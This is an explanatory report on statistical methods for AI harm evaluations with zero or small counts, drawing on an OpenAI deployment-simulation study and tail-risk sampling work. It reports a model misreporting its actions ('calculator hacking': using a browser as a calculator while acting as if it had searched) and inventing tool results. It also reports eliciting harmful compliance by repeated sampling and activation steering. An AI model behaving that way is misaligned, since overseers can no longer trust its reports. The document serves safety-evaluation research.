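The correction doesn't work if either count is zero. As y approaches zero, u does too, and the logarithm of u/r falls without limit. In that case, Canonero and Cowan use the uncorrected value, r* = r. Their method therefore gives the same p-values as the ordinary large-sample calculation, 0.021 for weapons and 0.0004 for self-harm. The correction does improve the results for categories with one or two baseline events.

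### Calibrating the curve by simulation

An evaluator can avoid the large-sample threshold by simulating how high the curve at zero, t(0), tends to be when the two models are equally harmful. This works like the E-test, but ranks results by t(0) instead of the standardised gap. Canonero and Cowan fix the background at the pooled estimate, which is 1.5 for weapons, and simulate many experiments with equal rates. The one-sided p-value is the share of these experiments in which the candidate does worse than the baseline and t(0) is at least as high as in the real data.

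For two small counts, the evaluator can easily add up the Poisson probabilities directly, without random numbers. The results at least as extreme as the weapons counts are three or more candidate events against none, seven or more against one, nine or more against two, and a few much rarer combinations. At a background of 1.5, their total probability is 0.043. The same calculation for self-harm, at a background of 4, gives 0.001.

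These p-values are about twice the large-sample ones. They are still lower than the conditional test's 0.125 and 0.004, because the simulation, like the E-test, doesn't hold the total number of events fixed.

Simulation is most useful when the model is too complicated for exact sums, for example because the evaluator is also uncertain how many harmful outputs the judge misses. It takes little compute at the thresholds evaluators use. With 10,000 simulated experiments, a p-value of 0.043 has a standard error of about 0.002, whereas physicists need many millions of simulations to confirm a p-value of 3 in 10 million. Rolke and colleagues recommend a coverage study whenever someone applies the profile likelihood to a new kind of problem, and this usually requires simulation too.

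The simulation has to start from some background, however, and the data don't reveal the true one. For the weapons counts, the p-value changes considerably with the value assumed:

| Background assumed in the simulation | One-sided p-value for 3 / 0 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.009 |
| 1 | 0.030 |
| 1.5 | 0.043 |
| 2 | 0.045 |
| 3 | 0.035 |
| 4 | 0.026 |

Every background up to 3 is within the rule of three's upper bound for a clean baseline of this size, and the p-value varies by a factor of five over that range. If an evaluator used the baseline's own estimate of zero, neither simulated model would ever produce harmful outputs. No simulated experiment would match the three observed events, so the p-value would be zero.

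One way to remove the p-value's dependence on the background is to report the highest p-value over all possible backgrounds. This makes the calculation an exact unconditional test that ranks results by the height of the curve. For weapons, the highest p-value is 0.045, at a background of about 1.9.

Calibrating an interval requires a separate simulation for each possible excess, usually with the background that fits best at that excess. When the baseline has zero events, the best-fitting background is zero for every excess above x/(1 + τ), so the simulations for the upper limit all use a baseline that can't produce harm. This is a minor problem for extremism, because the calibrated 95% upper limit is about 3.1, close to the rule of three, and a true background above zero would only make a result of 0/0 less likely. For other counts, the stated coverage isn't guaranteed if the true background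 differs from the fitted one. A Bayesian calculation averages over all possible backgrounds instead of choosing one, but the evaluator has to decide how to weight them.

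## Smoothing and Bayesian intervals for zero counts

A simple way to handle a zero count is smoothing, which adds a fraction of an event to the count. The estimated rate is then never zero, and the ratio of two rates is always finite. Smoothing is also a shortcut for a Bayesian calculation. OpenAI smoothed its zero counts in a large study that compared harm rates across successive models.

### OpenAI's deployment-simulation study

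In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a developer can forecast a new model's harm rates from conversations with the previous model. They took de-identified ChatGPT conversations, cut each off after a user's message, and had the candidate model write the next reply. A judge, GPT-5 Thinking, labelled the replies in 20 categories. Eleven covered disallowed content such as hate and self-harm, and the other nine were mostly forms of deception, such as inventing tool results. The forecast for each category was the share of replies with that label.

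After each release, the researchers ran the same judge on real conversations with the new model. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. In its summary of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI gives a median error of 1.5-fold and says that errors in the tail of the distribution can be roughly ten times larger.

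The main test was on GPT-5.4, for which the researchers registered three hypotheses in advance:

1. The simulation forecasts harm rates better than assuming that each rate stays where it was for the previous model.
2. It also forecasts them better than OpenAI's challenging prompts, the deliberately difficult test sets reported in system cards. This comparison covered nine categories.
3. No new kind of misaligned behaviour occurs in more than about 0.003% of ChatGPT conversations.

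The researchers revised their forecasts once before seeing the outcomes, and corrected two errors in the comparison data afterwards. The one-sided p-values for the first two hypotheses changed each time:

| Version of the forecasts | Against the previous rates | Against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, after release but before seeing outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
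| Corrected after seeing outcomes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The final figures don't support the first hypothesis. Williams and colleagues explain that GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories, so the old rates were hard to improve on as predictions. The simulation was closer to the new rate than the old rate was in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. They also say the second result isn't confirmatory, although its p-value is below 0.05, because they made the last corrections after seeing the outcomes.

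The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Chance in the simulated sample can't explain a gap that large, because even if the forecast had been smoothed up from zero events, the exact two-sided upper limit would be only about seven times the smoothed rate.

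To find the cause of such errors, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 answer prompts from its own real conversations. Any difference between the rate in these replies and its real rate must come from the simulated environment, such as tools that behave differently. Comparing these replies with its replies to GPT-5.2's prompts shows the effect of a change in what users ask. The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfectly simulated environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

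Outside researchers can't use private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the exercise with 100,000 public ones from the WildChat dataset. In the main study's comparison, the average error rose from 1.75-fold with recent private data to 2.44-fold with WildChat.

### Smoothed forecasts and raw outcomes

Williams and colleagues care most about multiplicative errors, such as a forecast that is five times too low. A zero count makes such an error infinite, so they estimated every rate by Jeffreys smoothing, which gives K events in N outputs the rate

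$$\frac{K+\tfrac12}{N+1}.$$

They didn't use smoothed outcomes in the hypothesis tests. There, they scored each forecast p by how improbable it made the actual count:

$$-\left[K\ln p+(N-K)\ln(1-p)\right].$$

Lower scores are better, and the true rate scores best on average. The outcome can be zero, but the forecast must be above zero because a forecast of zero gets an infinite score if even one event occurs.

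Suppose the forecast is 3 events in 10,000 outputs and the evaluator sees none in 10,000. If we add half an event to the observed count, the forecast looks six times too high, and if we add one event, it looks three times too high. We can calculate the likelihood without adding a constant, and the probability of seeing no events under the forecast is 5%.

Scoring by likelihood gives rare harms little weight, because common behaviours dominate the average. Fabricated facts occurred in about 322 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies, and extremism in fewer than 5. In the first test, the fabricated-facts forecast moved the total score about 70 times as much as the extremism forecast did, although the extremism rate had risen more than fivefold. A developer could therefore pass or fail this test almost regardless of its forecasts for the rarest harms.

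The third hypothesis also involves a zero count, because the audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. With 700,000 conversations, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.0004%. The researchers' threshold is about seven times higher because they assumed an auditor would reliably notice a new behaviour only if it appeared at least ten times. They also allowed for up to ten new behaviours, which leaves each a 0.5% chance of being missed. A behaviour has that chance of appearing fewer than ten times when its expected count is about 20, so the threshold is 20 in 700,000, or 0.00286%.

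That calculation assumes the audit never misses a behaviour that appears ten times. The only direct evidence for this is that the audit would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but that behaviour was fairly common.

### Zero counts in the study

None of the three earlier models had any extremism failures on the challenging prompts. To forecast real-world rates, the researchers fitted a line for each category, relating the logarithm of the test's failure rate to the logarithm of the real-world rate. Smoothing kept the logarithms finite, but it turned each zero count into a rate of 0.5/(N + 1), which depends only on N, the number of test conversations. The extremism line therefore related real-world rates to sample sizes. Its forecast for GPT-5.4 was 0.1 per 100,000, and the actual rate was 4.6.

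Non-violent wrongdoing had a similar problem. GPT-5.4 had no failures on those prompts. The forecast was 0.7 per 100,000, but the actual rate was 11.4 per 100,000.

These two categories account for 59% of the simulation's advantage over the challenging prompts. Repeating the researchers' test without them raises the p-value from 0.047 to 0.19, although a test on seven categories also has less statistical power than one on nine.

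Zero counts also affected the forecasts of direction. Among the disallowed-content categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted a rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, while the challenging prompts did so in 7. Three of the six misses for the challenging prompts were in extremism, where every model scored zero and the researchers counted the ties as wrong. Without extremism, the results are 9 of 10 and 7 of 10. Counting the ties as misses is reasonable, since a test with no events from any model can't reveal a change, but a larger set of extremism prompts might have.

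### Smoothed ratios depend on the constant

In the invented example, where both models gave 10,000 outputs, smoothing produces these ratios of the candidate's rate to the baseline's:

| Category | Half an event added | One event added |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud (42 / 30) | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Self-harm (8 / 0) | 17 | 9 |
| Weapons (3 / 0) | 7 | 4 |
| Extremism (0 / 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Harassment (0 / 5) | 0.09 | 0.17 |

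The constant makes no practical difference for fraud but nearly halves the estimate for self-harm. When the samples are equal in size and the baseline has no events, adding c events to each count gives a ratio of 1 + x/c, where x is the candidate's count. With eight candidate events, adding 0.5 gives a ratio of 17, while adding 0.1 gives 81. A report that the candidate is "17 times as harmful" therefore reflects the choice of constant as much as the difference between the models.

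The ratio for extremism is 1 only because the samples are the same size, so it does not show that the models are equal. If the baseline had shown no events in 50,000 outputs, its smoothed rate would be a fifth of the candidate's. The evaluator would then report that the candidate was five times as harmful, although neither model had produced a harmful output.

The choice of constant can reverse which model appears worse. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that, in an early run of the deployment simulation, 100.0000% of GPT-5.2's replies and 99.9991% of GPT-5.4's were free of extremism. The smallest samples that fit the card's figures across all categories are about 55,400 replies for GPT-5.2, with no extremism events, and 218,700 for GPT-5.4, with two. Adding half an event to each count makes GPT-5.4's rate 1.27 times GPT-5.2's, while adding one event makes it 0.76 times.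 The exact one-sided p-value is 0.64, so the counts are not evidence that either model is worse. In real traffic, the extremism rate later rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000.

### From smoothing to a posterior distribution

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the evaluator believes about a rate before the test. The data turn it into a posterior distribution. For a harm rate p, the usual prior is a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

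$$p^{\,a-1}(1-p)^{\,b-1}.$$

In this formula, the constants a and b set the prior's shape (b here isn't the background). After K events in N outputs, the posterior is another Beta distribution, with constants a + K and b + N − K. The prior acts like an earlier test with a events in a + b outputs. Setting both constants to 1/2 gives the Jeffreys prior, whose posterior mean is the smoothed rate OpenAI used. Setting both to 1 gives a flat prior, which treats all rates as equally likely and whose posterior mean adds one event to the count.

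Smoothing gives the mean of the posterior but not its spread. For a baseline with no events in 10,000 outputs, the smoothed rate is 0.5 per 10,000, but the 95% upper limit is 1.9 under the Jeffreys prior and 3.0 under the flat prior. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) found in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* that only the flat and Zellner priors, among common default priors, agreed with the rule of three. The Jeffreys limit is lower because that prior puts more weight on rates close to zero. A model whose true rate is just above 1.9 per 10,000 would show no events in about 15% of samples of that size.

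To compare two models, the evaluator gives each expected count its own prior. For Poisson counts the convenient choice is a Gamma distribution, and the common default priors are limiting cases of it, proportional to 1/λ^σ for an expected count λ. Babenov and Satunin derive the probability that the candidate's rate is higher:

$$P=\frac{1}{B(x+1-\sigma,\;y+1-\sigma)}\int_{1/(1+\tau)}^{1}t^{\,x-\sigma}(1-t)^{\,y-\sigma}\,dt.$$

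Here t is the probability that an event comes from the candidate, as in the conditional binomial test, and B is the constant that makes the total probability 1. Three default priors are the flat prior (σ = 0), the Jeffreys prior (σ = 1/2) and the scale-invariant prior (σ = 1). The scale-invariant prior gives no usable answer in a zero-count category because its posterior puts infinite weight on a background of zero.

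| Category | P, Jeffreys prior | P, flat prior | Exact one-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud (42 / 30) | 0.921 | 0.920 | 0.097 |
| Self-harm (8 / 0) | 0.9993 | 0.998 | 0.004 |
| Weapons (3 / 0) | 0.967 | 0.938 | 0.125 |
| Extremism (0 / 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Harassment (0 / 5) | 0.007 | 0.016 | 0.031, in the candidate's favour |

For weapons, a 96.7% probability that the candidate is worse sounds far stronger than a p-value of 0.125. Unlike the p-value, this probability depends on how plausible the prior makes each background. With the Jeffreys prior and zero baseline events, there is a 50% chance that the background is below 0.23 expected events. If it is that low, three candidate events are unlikely unless the candidate is worse.

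With a flat prior and equal sample sizes, one minus the posterior probability always equals the mid-p value, which is 0.0625 for weapons.

A posterior also gives the rate ratio an upper limit, which the exact interval lacks in a zero-count category. For self-harm, the 95% interval runs from 2.8 to about 17,000 under the Jeffreys prior and from 2.0 to 355 under the flat prior. Both intervals use the same counts, so the upper limits come from the priors. Evaluators who report such an interval should say which prior they used and treat only the lower end as evidence about the models.

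### False alarms at low backgrounds

An evaluator can use the posterior probability as a test by reporting that the candidate is worse whenever that probability exceeds 95%. With equal samples and no baseline events, this test requires three candidate events under the Jeffreys prior and four under the flat prior, compared with five for the exact test.

The Bayesian calculation doesn't guarantee that such a rule raises false alarms only 5% of the time, so Babenov and Satunin measured the rate. In the same simulations they used for the Li–Ma test, with a baseline sample five times the size of the candidate's, the Jeffreys rule's false-alarm rate stayed close to 5% at backgrounds above 2.5. With the flat prior, the rate reached about 8% at backgrounds below 2 and was still about a fifth too high at a background of 20. The scale-invariant prior produced too few false alarms, so it missed more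 real signals.

The Jeffreys rule also detected real signals slightly more often than the Li–Ma test, by at most about 2 percentage points at backgrounds of 2.5 and 10. Babenov and Satunin recommend it for backgrounds below 40, but it too exceeded its nominal error rate at some backgrounds below 0.5. They obtained these results with Poisson counts, and false alarms rose under every method when the counts varied more than a Poisson distribution predicts.

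Many zero-count categories have backgrounds that low. With τ = 5 and the Jeffreys prior, one candidate event against none in the baseline gives a posterior probability of 0.97 that the candidate's rate is higher, which is enough to trigger the rule. The exact p-value is 1/6. At a background of 0.2 (a harm rate of 1 in 50,000 with 10,000 candidate outputs), summing the Poisson probabilities gives a false-alarm rate of about 7%, as it did for the Li–Ma test.

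With samples of equal size, the excess false alarms occur at higher backgrounds. By the same calculation, the Jeffreys rule has a false-alarm rate of 0.9% at a background of 0.5, 3.1% at 1 and 6.5% at 3. With two samples of 10,000, the rate would therefore exceed the nominal 5% for harms that occur about 2 to 4 times in 10,000, and stay well below it for rarer ones. The rule is a reasonable compromise for screening categories, but an evaluator who has promised a strict 5% limit can't rely on it.

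### Priors from earlier models

Default priors treat the two models' harm rates as unrelated and allow the candidate to be thousands of times as harmful as the baseline. Evaluators usually know more than that, and an informative prior uses what they know, for example by starting from the harm rates of earlier models.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue that the choice of prior matters most when there are no events. In their example, a dye used in medical scans causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new dye has caused none in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% for the new dye, twelve times the old dye's rate. Default priors don't give one clear answer, because the upper limits from symmetric Beta priors range from almost zero to 1.8%.

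They instead choose a prior whose mean is the old dye's risk and which gives a 95% chance that the new dye's risk is below 0.75%. This prior carries only as much weight as data from 28 patients, yet the upper limit after the 167 cases with no events falls to 0.11%.

Their example also shows that an informative prior can easily imply more than the analyst intended. The Beta distribution that fits those two beliefs has a = 0.042, which puts most of its probability close to zero. It implies a more than 50% chance that the new dye's risk is below 1 in 500 million. Few doctors would accept that before seeing any patient data, and data with no events do not contradict it.

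For language models, OpenAI's study offers some evidence for informative priors, since the previous model's rates proved so hard to beat as forecasts. It also indicates how wide a prior should be. Across three successive releases and nine disallowed-content categories, the median change in the real-world rate was 1.5-fold in one direction or the other. A bell-shaped prior on the logarithm of the rate ratio, centred on no change and with half its weight within a factor of 1.5, would match that figure. Combining it with the probability of the observed split gives these results:

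| Category | P, Jeffreys prior | P, prior from earlier releases |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm (8 / 0) | 0.9993 | 0.97 |
| Weapons (3 / 0) | 0.967 | 0.79 |

The self-harm counts still clearly suggest that the candidate is worse. The weapons result now gives moderate grounds for suspicion, which seems a fairer reading of three events.

A prior fitted to all categories, like this one, could be too narrow for the rare harms that produce zero counts. Under this prior, a change of more than fivefold should happen in fewer than one in a hundred comparisons, but it happened in two of the 27 in the same data. Both were rises in extremism, the rarest category. Chance variation in small counts may explain part of the excess.

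A new model can also fail in ways its predecessors didn't. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, so a prior based on GPT-5 would have discounted the first cases. Centring the prior on "no change" is risky in a test meant to catch changes. The developer also has an interest in the result, and could choose a prior that makes a worse model look acceptable.

Engineers have faced this question with other kinds of software. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) note in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* that assessors have long used an old mechanical system's record to support claims about its replacement, but that software makes such arguments harder. They propose a conservative form of Bayesian inference in which the assessor states only a few beliefs and the method finds the least favourable result among all priors that fit those beliefs (*Demonstrating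 Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, 2022).

Suppose an evaluator assumes only that there is a 50% chance that a model's harm rate is at most 1 in 100,000. The model then produces 10,000 outputs without an event, and the evaluator wants to know how confident to be that the rate is at most 3 in 10,000. The least favourable prior puts half its weight at exactly 1 in 100,000 and half just above 3 in 10,000. The probability of seeing no events is about 90% at the first rate and 5% at the second, so the evaluator can be at least about 95% confident. This bound no longer depends on the prior's shape near zero, but it does depend on the initial 50%. With an initial 10%, the bound would be about 67%.

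Drug regulators accept informative priors under conditions that would also suit model evaluations. The FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), a draft guidance, covers trials that borrow data from earlier ones. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji, 2026) summarises what the FDA expects from drug companies, including explicit success criteria, a justified prior and an advance assessment of the design's error rates, often by simulation. An evaluator could likewise publish the prior before the test, along with its false-alarm rate when the models are equally harmful and the share of real increases it would miss. Another option is to estimate the prior from all the harm categories at once.

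## Testing many categories and choosing the sample sizes

Suppose a candidate model and a baseline are equally harmful, each with an expected count of one event in every category. In any one category, there is a 3% chance that the candidate has three or more events and the baseline has none. Across 20 independent categories, at least one such result appears in 45% of evaluations. A 3/0 row picked out of a long table may therefore reflect only chance.

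Formal tests also raise false alarms when there are many categories, and they do so more often when the harms are more common. With 10,000 outputs per model and 20 categories, the one-sided conditional test at the 5% level gives at least one false alarm in about 3% of evaluations if both models produce each harm at a rate of 1 in 10,000, and in 26% if the rate is 3 in 10,000. For common harms, the figure approaches 64%.

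### Bonferroni and Holm corrections

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% false-alarm allowance by the number of tests. The chance of at least one false alarm can't exceed the sum of the chances for each test, so it stays at or below 5% even if the tests are related.

With the five categories in the example, each test has a threshold of 0.01. Only self-harm has a one-sided p-value below it, at 0.004. If the same five rows came from a table of 20 categories, the threshold would be 0.0025, and the self-harm p-value would be above it.

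Holm's method gives the same guarantee and never finds fewer differences. With 20 categories, the evaluator sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The gain is small unless many categories have become worse. A result of 8/0 passes only if at least eight other categories have already passed.

R. E. Tarone proposed a larger improvement in 1990 for small counts. A category with three events in total can't produce a p-value below 0.125 with equal samples, so it can't cause a false alarm at a stricter threshold and needn't count towards the correction. The evaluator may exclude categories based on their total number of events, but not on how those events split between the models. Under Tarone's rule, 8/0 is significant among 20 categories if at most 12 of them have eight or more events in total.

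### The look-elsewhere effect

Physicists meet this problem when they search for a particle of unknown mass, because a chance excess could appear at any mass in the range. They call this the look-elsewhere effect. In *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics*, Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026) distinguish the local p-value, which is the probability that chance alone would produce an excess at least as strong at the mass where it appeared, from the global p-value, which is the probability of such an excess anywhere in the search. The global p-value divided by the local one is the trial factor. When the ATLAS experiment discovered the Higgs boson, the excess had a local significance of 5.9 standard errors and a global significance of 5.1, which corresponds to a trial factor of about 100.

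*Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) gives an example close to a table of 20 harm categories, in which a trial factor of 20 means that a global significance of three standard errors requires a local significance of nearly four. The trial factor for a fixed list of independent categories is at most the number of categories. A mass range has no fixed number of tests, and Gross and Vitells (2010) showed in *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics* that its trial factor grows in proportion to the local significance.

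Grosso and colleagues retell a story from Luis Alvarez's Nobel lecture about how easily people see patterns in such searches. A program called GAME hid an experimenter's real histogram among a hundred simulated ones that contained no signal. The first experimenter to try it picked two simulated histograms as significant and dismissed the rest, including his own. An evaluator could run the same check by hiding the real table of counts among tables simulated with equal harm rates.

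How much counts as "elsewhere" is less clear. OpenAI's August system card compared two candidate models with the baseline in eight categories, which makes 16 comparisons. An evaluator might also count earlier checkpoints, other test sets or the developer's previous releases. Physicists usually correct only for the search described in the paper, and rely on their strict discovery threshold to cover everything else. A 5% threshold leaves no margin for uncounted comparisons. *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma* (2013) advises physicists to choose the procedure before the analysis and to define the global p-value in the publication.

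Grosso and colleagues recommend treating a very broad search as a screening step, then testing anything it finds on independent data. This works well for harm categories. If a result of 8 events against 0 is not significant after correcting for 20 categories, the evaluator can collect 10,000 new self-harm outputs from each model and run one test at the ordinary 5% level. If the candidate's true rate is 8 in 10,000 and the baseline's is close to zero, the second test would find the difference 90% of the time. The candidate's true rate is probably somewhat lower than that, because the evaluator chose the category for its high count.

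If an evaluator reports 20 separate 95% upper bounds, the chance that at least one is too low can be as high as 64%. For all 20 to hold with 95% confidence, the bound after zero events has to rise from 3/N to about 6/N, since ln(20/0.05) is 5.99. Physicists don't correct exclusion limits for the look-elsewhere effect, partly because a particle can have only one mass, but a model can be harmful in many categories at once. A developer that releases a model only if every category passes doesn't need the higher bound, because a model with even one unacceptable category would fail that category's test at least 95% of the time.

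### What a larger baseline sample buys

In a zero-count category, the exact one-sided p-value is (1 + τ)^(−x), so a larger baseline sample lowers the number of candidate events needed:

| Exposure ratio (τ) | Events needed, one category | Events needed, 20 categories with Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 9 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 2 | 3 |
| 20 | 1 | 2 |

These figures apply only if the baseline count is still zero, which becomes less likely as the baseline sample grows. At a true rate of 0.5 in 10,000, a baseline sample of 10,000 has a 61% chance of containing no events, but a sample of 100,000 has only a 0.7% chance. The evaluator therefore needs to choose the sample sizes based on power, which is the probability of detecting a real difference, averaged over all the counts that might occur.

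Suppose the baseline's true rate is 0.5 in 10,000 and the candidate's is 6 in 10,000, twelve times as high. There are 20 categories, so each one-sided test has a threshold of 0.0025. For each possible baseline count, the evaluator finds the smallest candidate count that passes the conditional test, then adds up the Poisson probabilities of all passing pairs of counts.

| Candidate outputs | Baseline outputs | Power |
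|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 30,000 | 49% |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 71% |
| 20,000 | 20,000 | 58% |
| 4,000 | 36,000 | 22% |
| 30,000 | 30,000 | 87% |

With 10,000 outputs from each model, the evaluation would detect a twelvefold increase only 10% of the time. Adding baseline outputs raises this power substantially at first, but even knowing the baseline rate exactly would raise it to only 85%, because the candidate's count would still vary from sample to sample.

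With a total of 40,000 outputs per category, dividing them equally between the baseline and the candidate gives 58% power, while a τ of 9 gives 22% because so few outputs come from the candidate. Reaching 87% with equal samples takes 60,000 outputs per category, or 1.2 million across all 20. A large baseline sample makes more sense if the evaluator can compare it with several candidates, using the same prompts and judge.

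The evaluator has to fix the sample sizes in advance or use a method designed for repeated checks. Testing after each batch and stopping at the first significant result raises the chance of a false alarm. Clinical trials handle this by planning a few interim tests with stricter significance thresholds.

### A joint likelihood for all categories

An evaluator can test whether the candidate is worse overall instead of testing each category separately. The simplest joint model gives each category i its own background, b_i, but assumes that the candidate's rate is R times the baseline's in every category. The joint likelihood is the product of the Poisson probabilities for all the counts.

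For any given R, the best-fitting background is (x_i + y_i)/(R + τ_i), as it was for a single category. Substituting this into the likelihood and taking logarithms gives

$$\ln L(R)=\sum_i\left[x_i\ln R-(x_i+y_i)\ln(R+\tau_i)\right]+\text{constant}.$$

This is exactly the log-likelihood of the conditional binomial model, in which each event comes from the candidate with probability R/(R + τ_i). Böhning and Sangnawakij (2020) proved this for medical trials in *The identity of two meta-analytic likelihoods and the ignorability of double-zero studies*. Neither model uses trials with no events in either group, because both terms in the sum are zero when x_i and y_i are zero. Many researchers had believed that the Poisson model drew information from these trials and that only the binomial model discarded them.

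Categories with a zero in only one count contribute to a joint estimate. Böhning and Sangnawakij analysed 19 trials of two policies for inducing labour in overdue pregnancies. Eleven trials had no infant deaths and the other eight had deaths in only one group, so no trial alone gave a usable ratio. Across all the trials, one infant died under selective induction and nine died under routine induction. The joint model estimated a risk ratio of 0.11, with a 95% interval of 0.014 to 0.88.

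In the example table, τ is 1 throughout, so the joint likelihood depends only on the totals of 53 candidate events and 35 baseline events. The estimated ratio is 1.5, with an exact 95% interval of 0.97 to 2.4 and a two-sided p-value of 0.07. An evaluator who reported only this overall result would say the candidate might be slightly worse, but the self-harm counts alone give a lower bound of 1.7 for the ratio of self-harm rates.

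Pooling hides the self-harm result because fraud supplies 72 of the 88 events, and the five harassment events offset most of the eight self-harm events. The data also fit a common ratio poorly. If the ratio were 1.5 in every category, all eight self-harm events would come from the candidate only 1.7% of the time, and all five harassment events would come from the baseline only 1.0% of the time. A pooled ratio is useful when a change is likely to affect every category similarly, such as a general weakening of refusals, but it is a poor way to find one category that has become worse.

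Statisticians disagree about whether to drop categories in which both counts are zero. *ZIBGLMM* warns that omitting such studies may bias a medical meta-analysis, and proposes a model that allows for a subgroup with extremely low risk. The two positions rest on different assumptions. A 0/0 category carries no information about the ratio if each category's background rate is a free parameter, but if the background rates or the ratios come from a shared distribution, the category can help to estimate that distribution.

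### Hierarchical models and HiBayES

A hierarchical model is a compromise between separate tests and a single common ratio. It treats the categories' true values as draws from one distribution and uses all the data to estimate that distribution's centre and spread. Each category's estimate then moves towards the centre, and estimates based on little data move furthest. Statisticians call this shrinkage, or partial pooling.

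The UK AI Security Institute has built a framework and software package for such models. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, designed it for evaluations with groups of related tasks, sometimes with fewer than 20 results each. Their simplest model for the number of correct answers in domain j is

$$\text{correct}_j\sim\text{Binomial}(n_j,p_j),\qquad \ln\frac{p_j}{1-p_j}=\theta_j,\qquad \theta_j\sim\text{Normal}(\bar\mu,\sigma).$$

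When applied to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, the method gave estimated success rates of 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. Both estimates were close to the raw averages because the samples were large.

An evaluator studying rare harms can't copy that example's priors. They centre the overall rate on 50%, which puts a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 about eight standard deviations away. They also make it unlikely that the rates of two rare harms would differ by more than a factor of about 1.5. The framework lets users set their own priors, and Luettgau and colleagues recommend simulating data from the priors before the analysis, which would expose both problems.

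The shared distribution matters most in a category with no events. Suppose an evaluator centres the shared distribution of rate ratios on 1.5, with half of the categories within a factor of 1.5 of that centre. Neither model produced an event for extremism, so the result there is the shared distribution itself, with a central ratio of 1.5 and a 95% interval of 0.46 to 4.9. The extremism counts alone allow any ratio. The interval is narrower only because the evaluator assumes that extremism behaves like the other categories, which the evaluator can't check with the extremism data. For self-harm, the same distribution reduces the estimated ratio from infinity to about 3.

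Luettgau and colleagues argue that a hierarchical model needs no correction for multiple comparisons because it estimates everything at once. Shrinkage does make extreme results less common, which helps when the categories resemble one another. But it doesn't guarantee a 5% limit on false alarms, and it also pulls a category that is a true exception toward the others. With only five categories, the data provide little information about how much the categories vary, so the prior largely determines the amount of shrinkage.

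Their rule for comparing two models is also unsuitable for zero counts. Under this rule, the models are different if their 95% intervals don't overlap, and equivalent if one interval lies entirely inside the other. In the extremism category, the two intervals would be identical, so the models would count as equivalent even though neither had any events. An evaluator should instead calculate the posterior distribution of the ratio and report its full width.

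The framework is strongest on tasks with more varied results. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares it with simpler intervals and two kinds of bootstrap. The paper reports that, on a benchmark for AI agents, the framework's estimates of the effect of extra reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from a bootstrap that resampled whole groups. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses similar models to decide when an evaluation has enough data, based on the precision of the estimate. Neither result shows that the method can recover a harm rate from a category with no events.

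### Estimating rates too low for plain sampling

At a harm rate of 1 in 10 million, even a million outputs will usually contain no events. Importance sampling avoids the need for so many outputs by drawing them from a different model, called the proposal model, that produces the harm more often. Each harmful output then counts in proportion to how much less likely the original model was to write it:

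$$\hat p=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(\text{output}_i)}{q(\text{output}_i)}\,h_i.$$

Here k is the number of outputs, p and q are the probabilities that the original and proposal models give to each output, and h is 1 if the judge labels that output harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose 250 of the proposal model's 500 outputs are harmful, and the original model was 5,000 times less likely to write each of those 250. The estimate is then 250/(500 × 5,000), or 1 in 10,000.

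Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, create the proposal model by steering. They record the original model's activations on safe and unsafe examples, compute the average difference between the two, and add a multiple of it to the activations as the model writes. To keep the proposal close to the original, they can also mix the two models' probabilities for each token (a word or part of a word), or return to the original model after the first few tokens. They choose the settings using a tenth of the prompts.

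One study tested five models on 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer. When it was sampled 10,000 times per request, it complied at least once with 74% of the requests. Importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer outputs to match the estimates from plain sampling, and could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 outputs.

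That comparison excludes requests for which 10,000 plain samples produced no harmful answer, so the agreement doesn't extend to the zero-count cases where an evaluator would most want the method. Angell and colleagues report some far lower estimates, but plain sampling can't confirm them directly. A small rewording of one question about spreading xenophobia also raised Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful answer from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. A precise estimate for one prompt is therefore weak evidence about a whole category.

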